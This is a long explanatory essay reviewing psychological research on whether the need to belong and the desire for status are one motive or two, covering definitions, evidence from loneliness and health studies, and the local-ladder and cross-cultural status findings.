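# The need to belong and the desire for status: one human motive or two?

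## Acceptance, status, and four senses of "separable"

Psychologists use two motives, the need to belong and the desire for status, to explain much of social behaviour. The need to belong is a proposed drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, caring relationships. The desire for status is a wish for other people's respect and admiration. Most people seem to want both, and they often get both at once, so it is hard to tell whether both motives are basic or one exists for the sake of the other. Some psychologists think people want status because it helps them to be accepted, while others think people would want it even if it didn't.

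People can be liked without being respected, and vice versa. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, illustrate this with a friendly buffoon and an accomplished rival. In an office, the buffoon might be a kind, funny man who is bad at his job. His colleagues save him a seat at lunch but never ask what he thinks, so he has acceptance without status. The rival has status without acceptance because everyone seeks her judgement but nobody seeks her company.

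Acceptance, which many researchers call inclusion, means being liked and included by other people. It depends on relational value, the psychologist Mark Leary's term for how much another person values having a relationship with you. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging*, argue that people seek relational value in every kind of relationship, from marriage to membership of a club. It comes in degrees, and yours is high for a few people and zero for nearly everyone else alive. On their account, people feel accepted when their relational value in some setting is as high as they want it to be and rejected when it falls short, so a person can feel rejected even by someone who likes him.

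Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, add that people usually grant it for instrumental social value, which is how useful they think someone is to their own goals or the group's. People defer to someone who seems both good at the things that matter to them and willing to use that skill on their behalf. A confident but incompetent person can therefore hold high status until others notice the incompetence. Groups also need different things, so the same woman may have high status at work and low status in her family.

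Leary and Gabriel distinguish the two kinds of value by asking whether others would value the relationship just as much if the person no longer had the resource. A friend who loses her money is still a friend, but the only colleague who understands the accounting software may stop being invited to lunch once the firm replaces it. Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels (2014), in *The pursuit of status*, conclude that people gain respect and liking in different ways, and sometimes have to trade one for the other.

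Acceptance and status overlap in some cases. Teams, work groups and army units also accept and reject people, largely based on their ability to contribute, which is close to the basis for status. Status can also increase a person's relational value, because people like to have ties with those who help the group. Acceptance and status are still distinct, but these overlaps give a reason to expect the buffoon and the rival to be less common than people who have some of both or little of either.

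Power and dominance are easy to mistake for status. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as control over valued resources and status as the respect one has in the eyes of others. A supervisor who got his job through an uncle may have the power to fire people who do not respect him. Dominance is influence gained through fear or force. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, contrast it with prestige, which people earn by sharing expertise. Anderson and colleagues use "status" to mean prestige. They leave dominance out of their review and remark that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence by frightening people. The dispute about the status motive therefore concerns the desire for freely given respect.

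### A level of respect and a rank

Even with power and dominance set aside, "status" can mean either a level, which is how much respect a person gets, or a rank, which is where the person stands relative to others.

Suppose five colleagues rate one another for respect on a ten-point scale, and their average scores are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A year later, after they have all done good work, the scores are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Everyone's level of respect has risen by two points, but nobody's rank has changed. One person can rise in rank only if another falls, because the ranks of five people always add up to 15, whereas their levels of respect have no fixed total.

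Binning and Huo (2014), in *Understanding Status as a Social Resource*, make the same point with a manager who has one promotion and two candidates. Only one candidate can get the promotion, just as a school has only one valedictorian, but the manager can treat both with respect. Binning and Huo suggest that this difference between promotions and respect changes how people react to being denied them. Someone who misses the promotion can tell himself that one of the candidates had to, while someone who is treated rudely will probably conclude that the other person chose to be rude.

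Anderson and colleagues call status vertical and acceptance horizontal because giving someone status means placing that person above oneself. Two people can still look up to each other, if one defers on contracts and the other on design, so status need not follow a single ranking. Magee and Galinsky allow that a group may value several dimensions at once. Friedman, in *The Economics of Status*, likewise denies that one person's gain in status must be another's loss, although he grants that status is relative. But if a group values only one thing, someone must rank last.

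Acceptance is mostly horizontal, but it too involves some rank, especially in the closest relationships. Everyone in a village can like one another, but only one person can be somebody's best friend, and a man who wants to matter more to his wife than anyone else does wants a position as well as affection.

Philosophers argued about the step from level to rank long before psychologists did. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau used the term *amour-propre* for self-love that seeks recognition from others, and blamed it for much human misery. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Fred Neuhouser's *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* describes a disagreement among commentators about what makes it harmful. Joshua Cohen and others mainly blame its unequal form, the desire to be better off than others. On that reading, a society of equals could safely satisfy the wish for recognition.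 Neuhouser thinks equality is not enough, because people also want to be the best at something and to come first with the person they love. He still thinks a well-ordered society could accommodate those wishes without the misery.

The distinction matters for reading the evidence because researchers use "status" for both the level of respect a person receives and the person's rank. Anderson and colleagues count other people's ratings of respect as evidence about status, along with formal position in an organisation and income relative to the neighbours. The ratings measure levels, while the other two measure ranks. If everyone gained the same amount of respect, that would satisfy a person's wish for more respect but not a wish for higher rank.

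### Two words to watch

"Respect" can mean decent treatment as an equal or admiration for superior qualities. Philosophers usually draw this distinction in Stephen Darwall's terms, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003). Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act. That fact can simply be that she is a person, and on the usual modern view everyone is owed this form of recognition respect equally. Appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone, and it comes in degrees. Darwall confined it to moral character, so the admiration that goes with status is closer to what Stephen Hudson called evaluative respect, such as respect for a colleague as a scholar. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci instead distinguishes hierarchical from egalitarian respect. He argues that the hierarchical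 notion is more basic and that the egalitarian one comes mainly from the Enlightenment, and from Kant in particular.

Binning and Huo treat basic dignity, or whether someone is treated as a human being, as a yes-or-no matter, distinct from degrees of standing among human beings. Denying someone civil rights, for example, is a different kind of act from forgetting to call a judge "Your Honour". They also report that people take unfair and disrespectful treatment as a sign of exclusion. If so, a survey question such as "Do others treat you with respect?" may measure acceptance at least as much as status. A high score could mean that people admire the respondent, or only that they aren't rude to her.

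"Status" also has another meaning in some studies of children, where it refers to popularity. Each child names the classmates they like most and least, and the researchers describe a child whom many others like as having high status. In this report, that is called acceptance. Anderson and colleagues exclude such studies from their review for this reason. Readers can tell what "peer status" means in a study of schoolchildren by checking what the children were asked.

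### Getting along and getting ahead

The psychologist Robert Hogan earlier drew a similar contrast between getting along and getting ahead. *Socioanalytic Theory* (Hogan and Blickle, 2013) describes getting along as the need for attention, acceptance and approval, and getting ahead as the need for status and power, with a need for meaning as a further motive. Getting ahead is broader than the desire for status because it includes power, which someone can have without being respected, as when a nephew gets his post through an uncle. Evidence that people want to get ahead therefore doesn't by itself show that they want to be respected.

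David Bakan's contrast between agency and communion, from *The Duality of Human Existence* (1966), is broader still. Agency is the side of a living thing that protects, asserts and expands itself as an individual, and communion is the side that takes part in a larger whole through contact, openness and cooperation. Mahadevan and colleagues regard status as one manifestation of agency and acceptance as one manifestation of communion, but they warn against equating status with agency or acceptance with communion. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, had plenty of scope for agency but could have neither status nor acceptance, because both depend entirely on how other people see someone.

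### Four senses of "separable"

When psychologists say that the two motives are or are not separate, they may be making any of four claims. Two motives can be separable as concepts, as measured quantities, as causes with different effects, or as parts of a design, where a designer (or evolution) could leave out one and keep the other. The claims get harder to establish in roughly that order.

Two concepts are separate if we can coherently describe one thing without the other. The buffoon and the rival show that being liked and being respected are separate in this sense. But people can want two different goods for a single reason, so the examples don't show that the motives are separate. Ice cream and food in general are different concepts, yet Anderson and colleagues use the desire for ice cream as their example of a derivative motive, one that exists because its object serves some other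 motive (here hunger). No definition of status could settle whether the desire for it is derivative in the same way.

Defining acceptance and status clearly does not guarantee that they can be measured separately. Liking and respect go together in most groups, and questionnaires increase the overlap when they include questions about admiration in a scale for acceptance. If two scales correlate at 0.7, they share about half of their variance (0.7 squared is 0.49), but measurement error hides part of the true overlap. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 each, an observed 0.7 becomes 0.875, and the shared variance rises to about 77 per cent. The actual overlap between liking and respect has to be estimated from data. Even a very high figure would not show that they are one thing,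 because it could mean only that human groups tend to give both to the same people.

Even if acceptance and status can be measured separately, only one of them may have any effect. Respected people might be happier purely because others also like them, in which case respect would predict happiness without contributing to it. To show that each has its own effect, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other constant, or at least adjust for the other statistically, and find a difference in the outcome. Leary and Gabriel discuss a less direct approach to a related question, whether the wish for acceptance is itself one motive or several. Communities, working coalitions, mates, kin and friends accept people on different grounds, which suggests separate motives. But one tie can partly substitute for another, as when soldiers become a kind of family to each other, which suggests an underlying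 general motive. By the same test, the case for a common motive behind the desires for acceptance and status would be stronger if admiration made up for a lack of affection.

Different effects still do not show that one motive could exist without the other. A petrol engine produces motion and heat. These are different concepts, we measure them with different instruments, and they have different effects, since motion moves the car and heat warms the cabin. But nobody can build a petrol engine that produces motion without heat, because the same combustion produces both. The wishes for acceptance and for status could likewise be two results of one underlying process, and experiments that distinguish their effects would not rule this out.

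Derivation causes a different difficulty, because leaving a motive out of a design may not keep out the behaviour that usually goes with it. Money and food affect a person's life differently, and a designer could easily make a creature with hunger and no inborn interest in money. In a town with shops, that creature would still soon learn to want money. Similarly, if people want status because it brings acceptance, then an agent (human or artificial) that had only the wish for acceptance might come to seek status wherever status helped it to be liked. An agent might also seek status for reasons other than acceptance. *Social status part 2/2*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives what it calls the obvious instrumental reason to want to lead, which is that leaders get more of their other preferences satisfied, whatever those are.

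## The evidence that people need to belong

Psychologists asserted that people need one another long before anyone tested the claim properly. Abraham Maslow, for example, placed love and belonging after food and safety but before esteem in his hierarchy of needs, and offered no supporting data. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, stated the idea as a precise hypothesis and checked it against decades of published research.

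Baumeister and Leary proposed that all people have a drive to form and keep a minimum number of lasting, positive and significant relationships. To satisfy it, people need frequent contact with the same few others that is pleasant, or at least mostly free of conflict, and this contact must take place within a stable bond in which they care about one another's welfare. They predicted that someone with only the contact or only the bond would be better off than someone with neither, but would still feel that something was missing. A bartender who chats with strangers every night, for example, lacks the bond, and a woman whose husband spends months at sea lacks the contact.

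They were less sure that the concern has to be mutual. They thought the belief that someone else cares about you may matter most, and that caring in return may be only a preference.

The need to belong differs from a wish for pleasant company, which a new set of strangers could satisfy every evening. On Baumeister and Leary's account, strangers appeal mainly as possible friends, and time spent with people one dislikes does nothing to satisfy the need.

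The hypothesis also differs from early attachment theory, in which John Bowlby traced adult ties back to the child's tie to its mother. Bowlby thought even loyalty to an employer or a church grew out of that first tie and centred on a leader or supervisor. Baumeister and Leary think the need can attach to anyone, so a new friend or spouse can eventually replace a lost one. They imagine a young man with no family or close friends who gets all the belonging he needs from a radical political movement.

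### Nine criteria for a fundamental motive

Baumeister and Leary wanted to show that this drive is fundamental, so they first had to say what that would involve. In their view, a fundamental motive should:

1. take effect readily in all but adverse conditions;
2. produce emotions;
3. steer what people think about;
4. cause harm beyond passing distress when people can't satisfy it;
5. lead people to act so as to satisfy it, and to ease off once they have enough;
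6. exist in everyone;
7. not derive from another motive;
8. affect many kinds of behaviour;
9. help to explain things outside psychology, such as patterns in history or economics.

The fourth criterion separates a need from a want. People who want a sports car and can't have one may be unhappy for a while, but they don't fall ill.

Baumeister and Leary also wrote that their hypothesis would be false if many people lived happy and healthy lives in isolation, or if many people had no reaction to the prospect of gaining or losing important relationships.

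### Forming bonds and keeping them

The best-known experiments concern how easily people form bonds. In the Robbers Cave study, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took boys who had never met to a summer camp and divided them at random into two groups. The boys quickly became loyal to their own group, and more loyal once they discovered a rival group. When the researchers later merged the groups and gave them shared goals, the boys adjusted to the new group fairly quickly, although the old hostility made this harder.

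Henri Tajfel and his colleagues planned to start with groups too trivial for members to favour one another, then add features one at a time until favouritism appeared. But when they sorted people into arbitrary categories and asked them to hand out rewards, people favoured their own category straight away. One possible reason was that participants assumed the others in their category were like them. Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn ruled this out in 1980 by assigning people to groups with a random lottery, which still produced favouritism.

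These experiments show that people take sides very easily, but the hypothesis is about lasting bonds of concern, and people can give more money to an anonymous member of their own category without having such a bond. The effect also isn't perfectly reliable. Rabbie and Horwitz found in 1969 that random division alone produced no preference for one's own group on their measures, and that a preference appeared only after one group won a transistor radio in a coin toss. The Robbers Cave study is more relevant because the boys lived together, but it followed a small number of boys for a short time.

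Bonds that form in unpleasant conditions are especially informative because shared misery should put people off each other if they simply come to like whoever is around when good things happen. Latané, Eckman and Joy gave people electric shocks together and found that they liked each other more than people who had received no shocks did, though the effect was statistically significant only among firstborn children. Elder and Clipp studied veterans of the Second World War forty years later and found the closest ties among men who had been through heavy combat together and lost comrades. Their study is observational, but unlike the laboratory experiments, it concerns real and lasting bonds.

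People are also slow to end relationships. Members of training groups that will end on a set date promise to stay in touch and plan reunions, most of which never take place. Many divorced couples remain attached in some way, and widows often grieve severely even for husbands they had been unhappy with. None of this evidence is experimental, since researchers cannot ethically separate couples at random, and much of it has other explanations. Divorced parents may have children to raise together, and a woman who stays with a violent husband may not have the money to leave. Baumeister and Leary concede that this evidence is less conclusive than they would like.

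### Thought and emotion

Most of the evidence about thought comes from experiments. When people in a group take turns reading words aloud, each person remembers their own words well but the words read just before and after them badly. Brenner found the same pattern around the words read by a person's dating partner, as if the partner's turn were partly the person's own. Daniel Wegner and his colleagues found that dating couples did better on a memory test than pairs of strangers, apparently because the couples already had an understanding about who would remember what. The couples lost this advantage when the researchers divided the task for them.

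Baumeister and Leary rate this evidence as methodologically strong, though they note that in some of the experiments participants only expected to meet a stranger. However, people also think hard about bosses, creditors and rivals, so close attention to someone shows that the person matters without showing why.

The evidence on emotion comes mostly from surveys and observation. In one study, loneliness had a correlation of −0.71 with feeling included and accepted, so the two shared about half their variance. Ira Reiss checked reports of cultures without sexual jealousy and found that none held up. Mathes, Adams and Davies expected losing a partner to cause anxiety by threatening self-esteem, but found that the loss was linked to anxiety directly.

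Some of this research also bears on the two-part form of the hypothesis, that people need both a bond and contact. Lonely people spend about as much time with others as everyone else does, but less of it with friends and family, as one would expect if contact without a bond is not enough. Couples who live apart for work have a bond but less contact. They value the marriage but miss small talk, and they find the telephone good for exchanging information but poor for enjoying each other's company.

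Baumeister and Leary found much less evidence about people who have plenty of contact but no bond. They relied on impressionistic studies of prostitutes, many of whom try to turn clients into regulars, and they admit that they found nothing rigorous. So the general claim that people need close ties has better support than the specific claim that they need contact and a bond together.

### Harm when people lack ties

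To call belonging a need, Baumeister and Leary needed evidence that people are harmed without it. They had a great deal, but nearly all of it was correlational. Married people died at lower rates than single, divorced or widowed people. Rates of admission to mental hospitals were at least three times higher among divorced people than married people, and in some studies up to 22 times higher. But illness can also end friendships and marriages, or stop people from marrying. Among researchers who tried to account for this, Goodwin and colleagues found that married cancer patients survived longer than single ones even after adjusting for the timing of diagnosis, treatment and smoking. Harry Harlow and colleagues showed experimentally that animals raised without adequate care developed abnormally, but researchers can't run the same experiment on children.

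The studies have since become much larger. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) combined 86 studies of older adults. Across the 52 that related loneliness to death from any cause, with about 309,000 participants, the hazard ratio was 1.14, meaning lonely people died at a rate 14 per cent higher than others. Results varied widely, and Nakou and colleagues estimated that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.89, a lower death rate among the lonely, to 1.46. They also found signs that studies with weak or null results had gone unpublished, in which case the true average is probably smaller.

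Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, while social isolation is an objective lack of contact. In *Is My Loneliness Killing Me?*, Yoneda, Jackson and colleagues (2026) tried to separate their effects. They ran the same analyses on 11 long-term studies covering 175,070 people in 18 countries, and a journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data. The hazard ratios below are for each additional point on a scale from 0 to 10. "Adjusted" means the analysis held the other factor constant.

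| Outcome | Loneliness | Loneliness, adjusted | Isolation | Isolation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cognitive impairment | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Death | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The figures look small because they are for a single point on the scale. If the effect is the same all along the scale, someone five points lonelier than a neighbour has a death rate about 28 per cent higher (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). Yoneda and colleagues expected isolation to predict cognitive impairment more strongly than loneliness, but found the opposite. This fits Baumeister and Leary's view that people need to perceive a bond, and that being around others is not enough.

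It's still unclear how much loneliness itself harms health. As *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* points out, most of the research is observational and measures people only once. Following people over time helps, but doesn't solve the problem. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared adults who had a recorded diagnosis of loneliness with similar adults who did not. After five years, 11.3 per cent of the first group and 9.7 per cent of the second had died, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. But the difference was already 1.4 points after one year. Even with matched groups, one would expect that pattern if doctors tend to record loneliness in patients who are already seriously ill.

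Genetic data can also help test whether loneliness causes disease, because an illness can't change the genes a person was born with. If loneliness causes a disease, people with genetic variants that make loneliness more likely should get that disease more often. Scimex's *Loneliness may not be a direct cause of disease, genetic study suggests* describes how Jihui Zhang and colleagues tested this with 476,100 people in Britain. Over about 12 years, lonely people had a higher risk of 30 of the 56 diseases examined. The researchers had genetic data for 26 of those 30, and for most of the 26 they found no genetic evidence that loneliness was the cause.

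Because of this result, the link between loneliness and physical disease is weaker evidence for a need than it seems from the size of the studies. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, though. Known genetic variants predict loneliness only weakly, so the method can miss real effects, and psychological harm would also satisfy the fourth criterion. Experiments in which researchers exclude people give more direct evidence of cause, but only for short-term effects.

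### Breadth and derivation

The evidence that the need to belong is universal comes partly from anthropology. People in every known society live in small groups and deal with each other face to face. The need also has a plausible evolutionary explanation, which is that people in groups could share food and defend themselves, while a loner who competed with a group for the same food would usually lose. Baumeister and Leary say only that this hypothesis survived several tests it might have failed.

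To show that the need to belong affects a wide range of behaviour, Baumeister and Leary cite examples that include helping and religion. Bystanders in a crowd of strangers often fail to help in an emergency, but members of a close-knit group help more when the group is larger. People join and leave religious groups more because of social ties than because of doctrine. Baumeister and Leary also suggest that the pursuit of power may serve the need to belong.

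Gabriel (2020), in *Reflections on the 25th anniversary of Baumeister & Leary's seminal paper*, describes how researchers have widened the need to belong from close relationships to social connections of every kind, including ones as slight as a conversation with a stranger. She reports that the 1995 article had been cited 22,000 times, over 10,000 of them in the previous five years, and she expects the need to belong to become the underlying theory of social psychology.

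The wide range of behaviour that the theory explains is good evidence only if the theory could have failed to fit some of it, and it isn't always clear that it could have. Leary and Gabriel say that people conform to their groups in order to be accepted, and that people stand out from their groups in order to be uniquely valuable to others, and therefore accepted. Marilynn Brewer instead explained standing out by a separate need to be distinct. Leary and Gabriel may be right about both behaviours, but if conformity and nonconformity both count in favour of the theory, neither is much of a test of it.

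The claim that the need to belong doesn't derive from some other motive is, in Baumeister and Leary's words, "probably the least well supported aspect of our theory". They knew of no clear evidence that the need does derive from another motive, but they said it's hard to collect data showing that a motive is not derivative.

Baumeister and Leary do have some indirect arguments that the need to belong isn't derived from another motive. One is that people form bonds in so many settings, often with nothing practical to gain, that the wish for them is unlikely to serve some narrower purpose. This isn't very persuasive, because people want money in nearly every setting too, and they want it for the sake of other things. A better argument is that infants become attached to their caregivers long before they can work out what anyone will do for them. There was also early evidence that the brain's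 own opioids play a part in both bonding and grief. However, Baumeister and Leary distinguish an infant's attachment to a caregiver from a general need to belong. This attachment is good evidence that people have some underived wish for closeness, but it doesn't show that an adult's wish to be accepted by colleagues or neighbours is also underived.

A person may want friends for their own sake, even if that desire evolved because friends helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people can want sex without wanting children.

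Nobody has proved that the need to belong doesn't derive from some other motive, so anyone who won't call the desire for status fundamental without such proof can't call the need to belong fundamental either. To compare the two fairly, one has to ask whether there is positive evidence that either motive serves another.

### One motive or five?

In 2022, Leary and Gabriel called "need to belong" an imprecise name. People belong to clubs and teams, but we don't usually talk about belonging to a neighbour or a best friend, and much of the research concerns acceptance by individuals. They now write of a motive for "acceptance and belonging", though they admit the term is more cumbersome.

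They also concede that some attempts to be accepted have nothing to do with an evolved need. A businessman may join a trade association only to meet customers, without caring about the people in it. So researchers can't count every effort to join a group or please its members as evidence of a need to belong. They have to know whether the person would still seek acceptance if it brought no other benefit.

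A more serious question is whether there is a single need at all. Leary and Gabriel take up a proposal by Kirkpatrick and Ellis that people may have separate motives for five kinds of tie:

- **Community**, such as a tribe or nation, which accepts people for their shared heritage or culture.
- **Coalition**, such as a hunting party or work team, which accepts people who can contribute to its goals.
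- **Mate**, where acceptance depends on a person's value as a partner.
- **Kin**, where it depends on genetic relatedness and a willingness to make sacrifices for the family.
- **Friend**, where it depends on being a reliable source of company and support.

The argument for separate motives is that natural selection may have produced different mechanisms for different problems. Finding a mate and joining a hunting party, for example, required different solutions and had different consequences for survival and reproduction.

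Leary and Gabriel give several reasons to think the motives are at least connected. Some faults, such as cruelty and dishonesty, count against a person in every kind of relationship. Rejection produces mostly the same emotions whoever does the rejecting. This is suggestive, but five separate motives could trigger the same emotions, just as a burn and a broken bone both cause pain.

A better test is whether one kind of tie can substitute for another, and the older evidence that Baumeister and Leary reviewed is mixed. Women in prison often formed make-believe families, with fellow inmates as parents, spouses and children. Linda Beckman found that the happiness of childless elderly widows depended on how much contact they had with other people and how good it was, while for elderly women with children, the amount of contact made no difference. In both cases one kind of tie seems to have partly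 substituted for another. But the women in prison also tried hard to keep in touch with their real children, and Coyne and DeLongis concluded from a review of research on social support that good relationships with other people do not make up for a bad marriage.

The most likely reading is that people have both a general wish for acceptance and some more specific wishes that only certain people can satisfy. But Leary and Gabriel say that nobody has examined the question carefully. They also leave open whether people are pursuing acceptance or avoiding rejection, which would be another way to divide the motive.

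If belonging is really five motives, then adding status makes at least six, and perhaps more, since the same evolutionary argument might also justify dividing the desire for status. It would still make sense to speak of two groups of motives if the five had more in common with one another than any of them had with the desire for status. The coalition motive makes that doubtful, because coalitions choose their members on much the same basis as people grant status. The wish to be a valued member of a work team may therefore be more like the wish for status than like the wish to be loved by one's parents.

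The desire for status might then derive from the wish for a place in a coalition and have little to do with the wish for friends or family. Asking whether it derives from the need to belong would therefore be too simple.

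## The evidence for a status motive

Twenty years after Baumeister and Leary argued that the need to belong is fundamental, Anderson and colleagues argued the same for the desire for status. They picked out four criteria that theories of motivation tend to share and derived nine predictions from those criteria.

| Criterion | Predictions |
|---|---|
| The motive affects long-term well-being and health | People with higher status are happier (1), have higher self-esteem (2) and suffer less mental and physical illness (3) |
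| It drives a wide range of behaviour | People watch status closely (4), act to gain and keep it (5), prefer groups that give them more of it (6) and react strongly when they might lose it (7) |
| It doesn't derive from another motive | Status has effects even after adjusting for acceptance (8) |
| It is universal | The desire appears across cultures, sexes, ages and personalities (9) |

They concluded that published research shows the desire for status meets all nine criteria, though they had less evidence on universality than on the rest. Their test of whether the desire for status derives from another motive is narrower than the criterion. A fundamental motive should have effects beyond those of every other fundamental motive, but they closely examine only the need to belong. Even if they are right that the desire for status doesn't derive from the need to belong, it might derive from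 a wish for control or competence.

Earlier research seemed to count against a status motive, because money, power and good looks do little for happiness or self-esteem. Twenge and Campbell, for example, combined 446 samples with more than 300,000 participants and found a correlation of only 0.08 between self-esteem and socioeconomic status (income, education and occupation). Anderson and colleagues reply that people get status from those around them, so a rich woman with equally rich neighbours gets no deference for her money. They therefore left out studies of power, dominance and income rank within a whole country, but kept studies that compare people's incomes with their neighbours'. *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015) gives some support to this focus on local status, since it found that people's judgements of their standing among those close to them and their standing in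 the wider world were two separate factors.

Anderson and colleagues had a good reason for limiting their review as they did, but local income is a poor proxy for respect, because a household that earns more than its neighbours may be happier for other reasons. Leaving out dominance also limits the conclusion. Zeng et al. describe a dispute about whether people gain rank through threats, as other great apes do, or whether coercion has little or no part in human status. If people also want high rank even when nobody respects them, a review of respect won't cover that desire.

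### Happiness and the local ladder

In *The Local Ladder Effect*, a 2011 working paper, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues tested whether people are happier when their own groups respect them. *Psychological Science* published the four studies in 2012. In each study, the researchers measured well-being by combining life satisfaction, positive emotions and reverse-scored negative emotions.

The researchers began with 80 students in 12 college groups, such as sororities. Members rated how much each of the others was respected, admired and looked up to. To measure each student's status, the researchers averaged these ratings with the student's self-rated status and the number of leadership posts the student had held. Status predicted well-being with a standardised coefficient of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for family income. The researchers dropped two other groups because their members hardly agreed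 about who had status. Those groups may have had no clear status order.

The average coefficient across the studies was 0.45, according to the 2015 review. So if one person's status is a standard deviation higher than another's, we should expect the first person's well-being to be a little under half a standard deviation higher. That is a large effect for research on happiness.

It's less clear how much of this effect is due to acceptance. In a sample of 315 people from around the United States, status had a coefficient of 0.30 after adjusting for socioeconomic status, gender, ethnicity and extraversion. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers also adjusted for people's sense of power. When they adjusted for feelings of acceptance instead, it fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Yet Anderson and colleagues write in the review that self-reported status still predicted well-being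 after controlling for acceptance. They may have meant another analysis, perhaps one without extraversion, but the working paper doesn't include it. The abstract of the published version, *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), attributes the effects to feelings of power and social acceptance.

The 0.09 has a standard error of 0.05, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.19. Most of the link in this sample therefore went together with feeling accepted, and it's uncertain whether anything was left over. Status could still make people happier, because respected people may get more invitations that make them happy, and adjusting for acceptance would hide that effect. But we would expect the same pattern if people wanted status for the sake of acceptance.

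The experiment gives better evidence that status has an effect of its own. The researchers showed 228 people a ten-rung ladder and had some compare themselves with people on the bottom rung, who had no respect, admiration or influence in any of their groups, and others with people on the top rung, who had a great deal. Those who compared themselves with the bottom rung reported higher well-being than those who compared themselves with the top, by a little over half a standard deviation. The same exercise with wealth, education and jobs made no difference. According to the review, the status exercise did not change how accepted people felt.

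However, the instructions mentioned influence as well as respect, so the exercise may have changed people's sense of power. The criterion also requires lasting well-being, which is very different from a lift in mood after a few minutes of imagining.

To study changes over a longer period, the researchers followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it, when most had moved into new workplaces. The students' happiness rose and fell with their status, whatever happened to their incomes, with a coefficient of 0.22 linking the two changes. But the students rated both their status and their happiness themselves, and someone cheerful may well think that his colleagues admire him. Peer ratings reduce this problem in the study of college groups, although self-ratings made up a third of the measure.

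Later work extends the finding to self-esteem. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* (2021), named for the theory that self-regard gauges status, reports that respect and admiration predict self-esteem better than socioeconomic status does, even after adjusting for personality. In one of its experiments, making people feel more respected raised their self-esteem at that moment.

### Respect in 123 countries

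Tay and Diener (2011) compared how well satisfying different needs predicted well-being among more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. As Anderson and colleagues report, respect was the strongest predictor of positive and negative feelings, ahead of mastery and other social needs. It predicted well-being in every region, independently of belonging.

Tay and Diener measured respect by asking people whether they felt treated with respect and whether they felt proud of something. Someone who answers yes to the first question may mean only that nobody is rude to them.

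The question about pride may partly measure status, since people often feel proud of things that others admire. But it doesn't refer to other people, and a man can be proud of his tomatoes, so it must also measure competence. Pride is also a pleasant emotion, so we should expect it to predict positive feelings whether or not status matters.

The survey is therefore good evidence that people almost everywhere are happier when others treat them decently, and that having friends doesn't fully explain this. It's much weaker evidence that people are happier when they have high status.

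### Low standing and illness

Much of the evidence that low status harms health comes from studies that use another ladder. It has the people with the highest standing in their community at the top and those with the lowest at the bottom, and researchers ask people to mark their own place on it. In one study by Goodman and colleagues, people's answers explained an extra 9.5 per cent of the variation in depressive symptoms, beyond age, gender and race. But depression can also make people rate their own standing lower.

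Sheldon Cohen's study of colds is harder to explain that way. He exposed 106 people to a cold virus and watched them in quarantine for five days. People who ranked themselves lower in their community were more likely to develop an infection, even after adjusting for health habits. Because they caught the cold in quarantine, it can't have lowered their standing at home. But Anderson and colleagues don't list this study among those that also adjusted for income and education, so poverty could explain the result.

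They also cite a review by Lee Ellis of 165 studies of status and health, all but four of which found worse health at lower status. Some of those studies measured occupation, which affects health in many ways besides respect, so the review is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests.

### What people do for status

At one company, all the vice presidents started with identical offices and a desk set that held one pen. One of them moved up to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three-pen sets. This is only an anecdote, which Anderson and colleagues take from the psychologists Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif, but it's hard to see what the vice presidents wanted except status.

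Flynn and colleagues found that business students who pay close attention to the impression they make reported a stronger desire for status than their classmates did. These students also gave more help than others and asked fewer people for help. They could have given help to be liked as well as to be respected. Asking fewer people for help is better evidence of a status motive, because asking someone for a favour tends to make that person like you more but can make you look less able.

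In one experiment, Griskevicius and colleagues asked some participants to imagine starting a job with a chance of promotion, and others to imagine losing and then finding a concert ticket. Those who had imagined the job were more likely to choose an environmentally friendly product over a more luxurious one that worked better. In related work, people made such choices more often in a shop than when buying online in private. Anderson and colleagues take this as direct evidence that people make sacrifices for status. But other people rated buyers of green products as nicer and more caring, so the buyers may equally have been trying to seem likeable. Imagining a promotion also brings to mind money and power as well as status.

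People react strongly when they might lose status. They get angry when others insult them in public and stressed when others judge their competence. Such a wide range of behaviour makes a desire for status plausible, though the pens and the refusal to ask for help are better evidence than the green products.

### Do people everywhere want status?

Anderson and colleagues admit that there is little cross-cultural research on status, but some of it covers small-scale societies. Chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for prestige by giving away their possessions. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on conspicuous goods such as watches and radios. Villagers in Fiji associate expressions of pride with high status, although this shows only that they can recognise status.

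Societies that insist on equality are a harder test, and Anderson and colleagues don't discuss them. Many foraging groups have no chiefs and mock anyone who behaves like one. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittle the meat that a successful hunter brings home. One man told him they do this because a young hunter who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants. Christopher Boehm later argued that such groups stay equal because ordinary members join together against anyone who tries to dominate them.

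If Boehm is right, foragers may want rank even though they live as equals. They would have little reason to mock their hunters if none of them ever came to think himself better than the others. But the mockery doesn't show that everyone wants rank, and it is aimed at bossiness at least as much as at seeking admiration.

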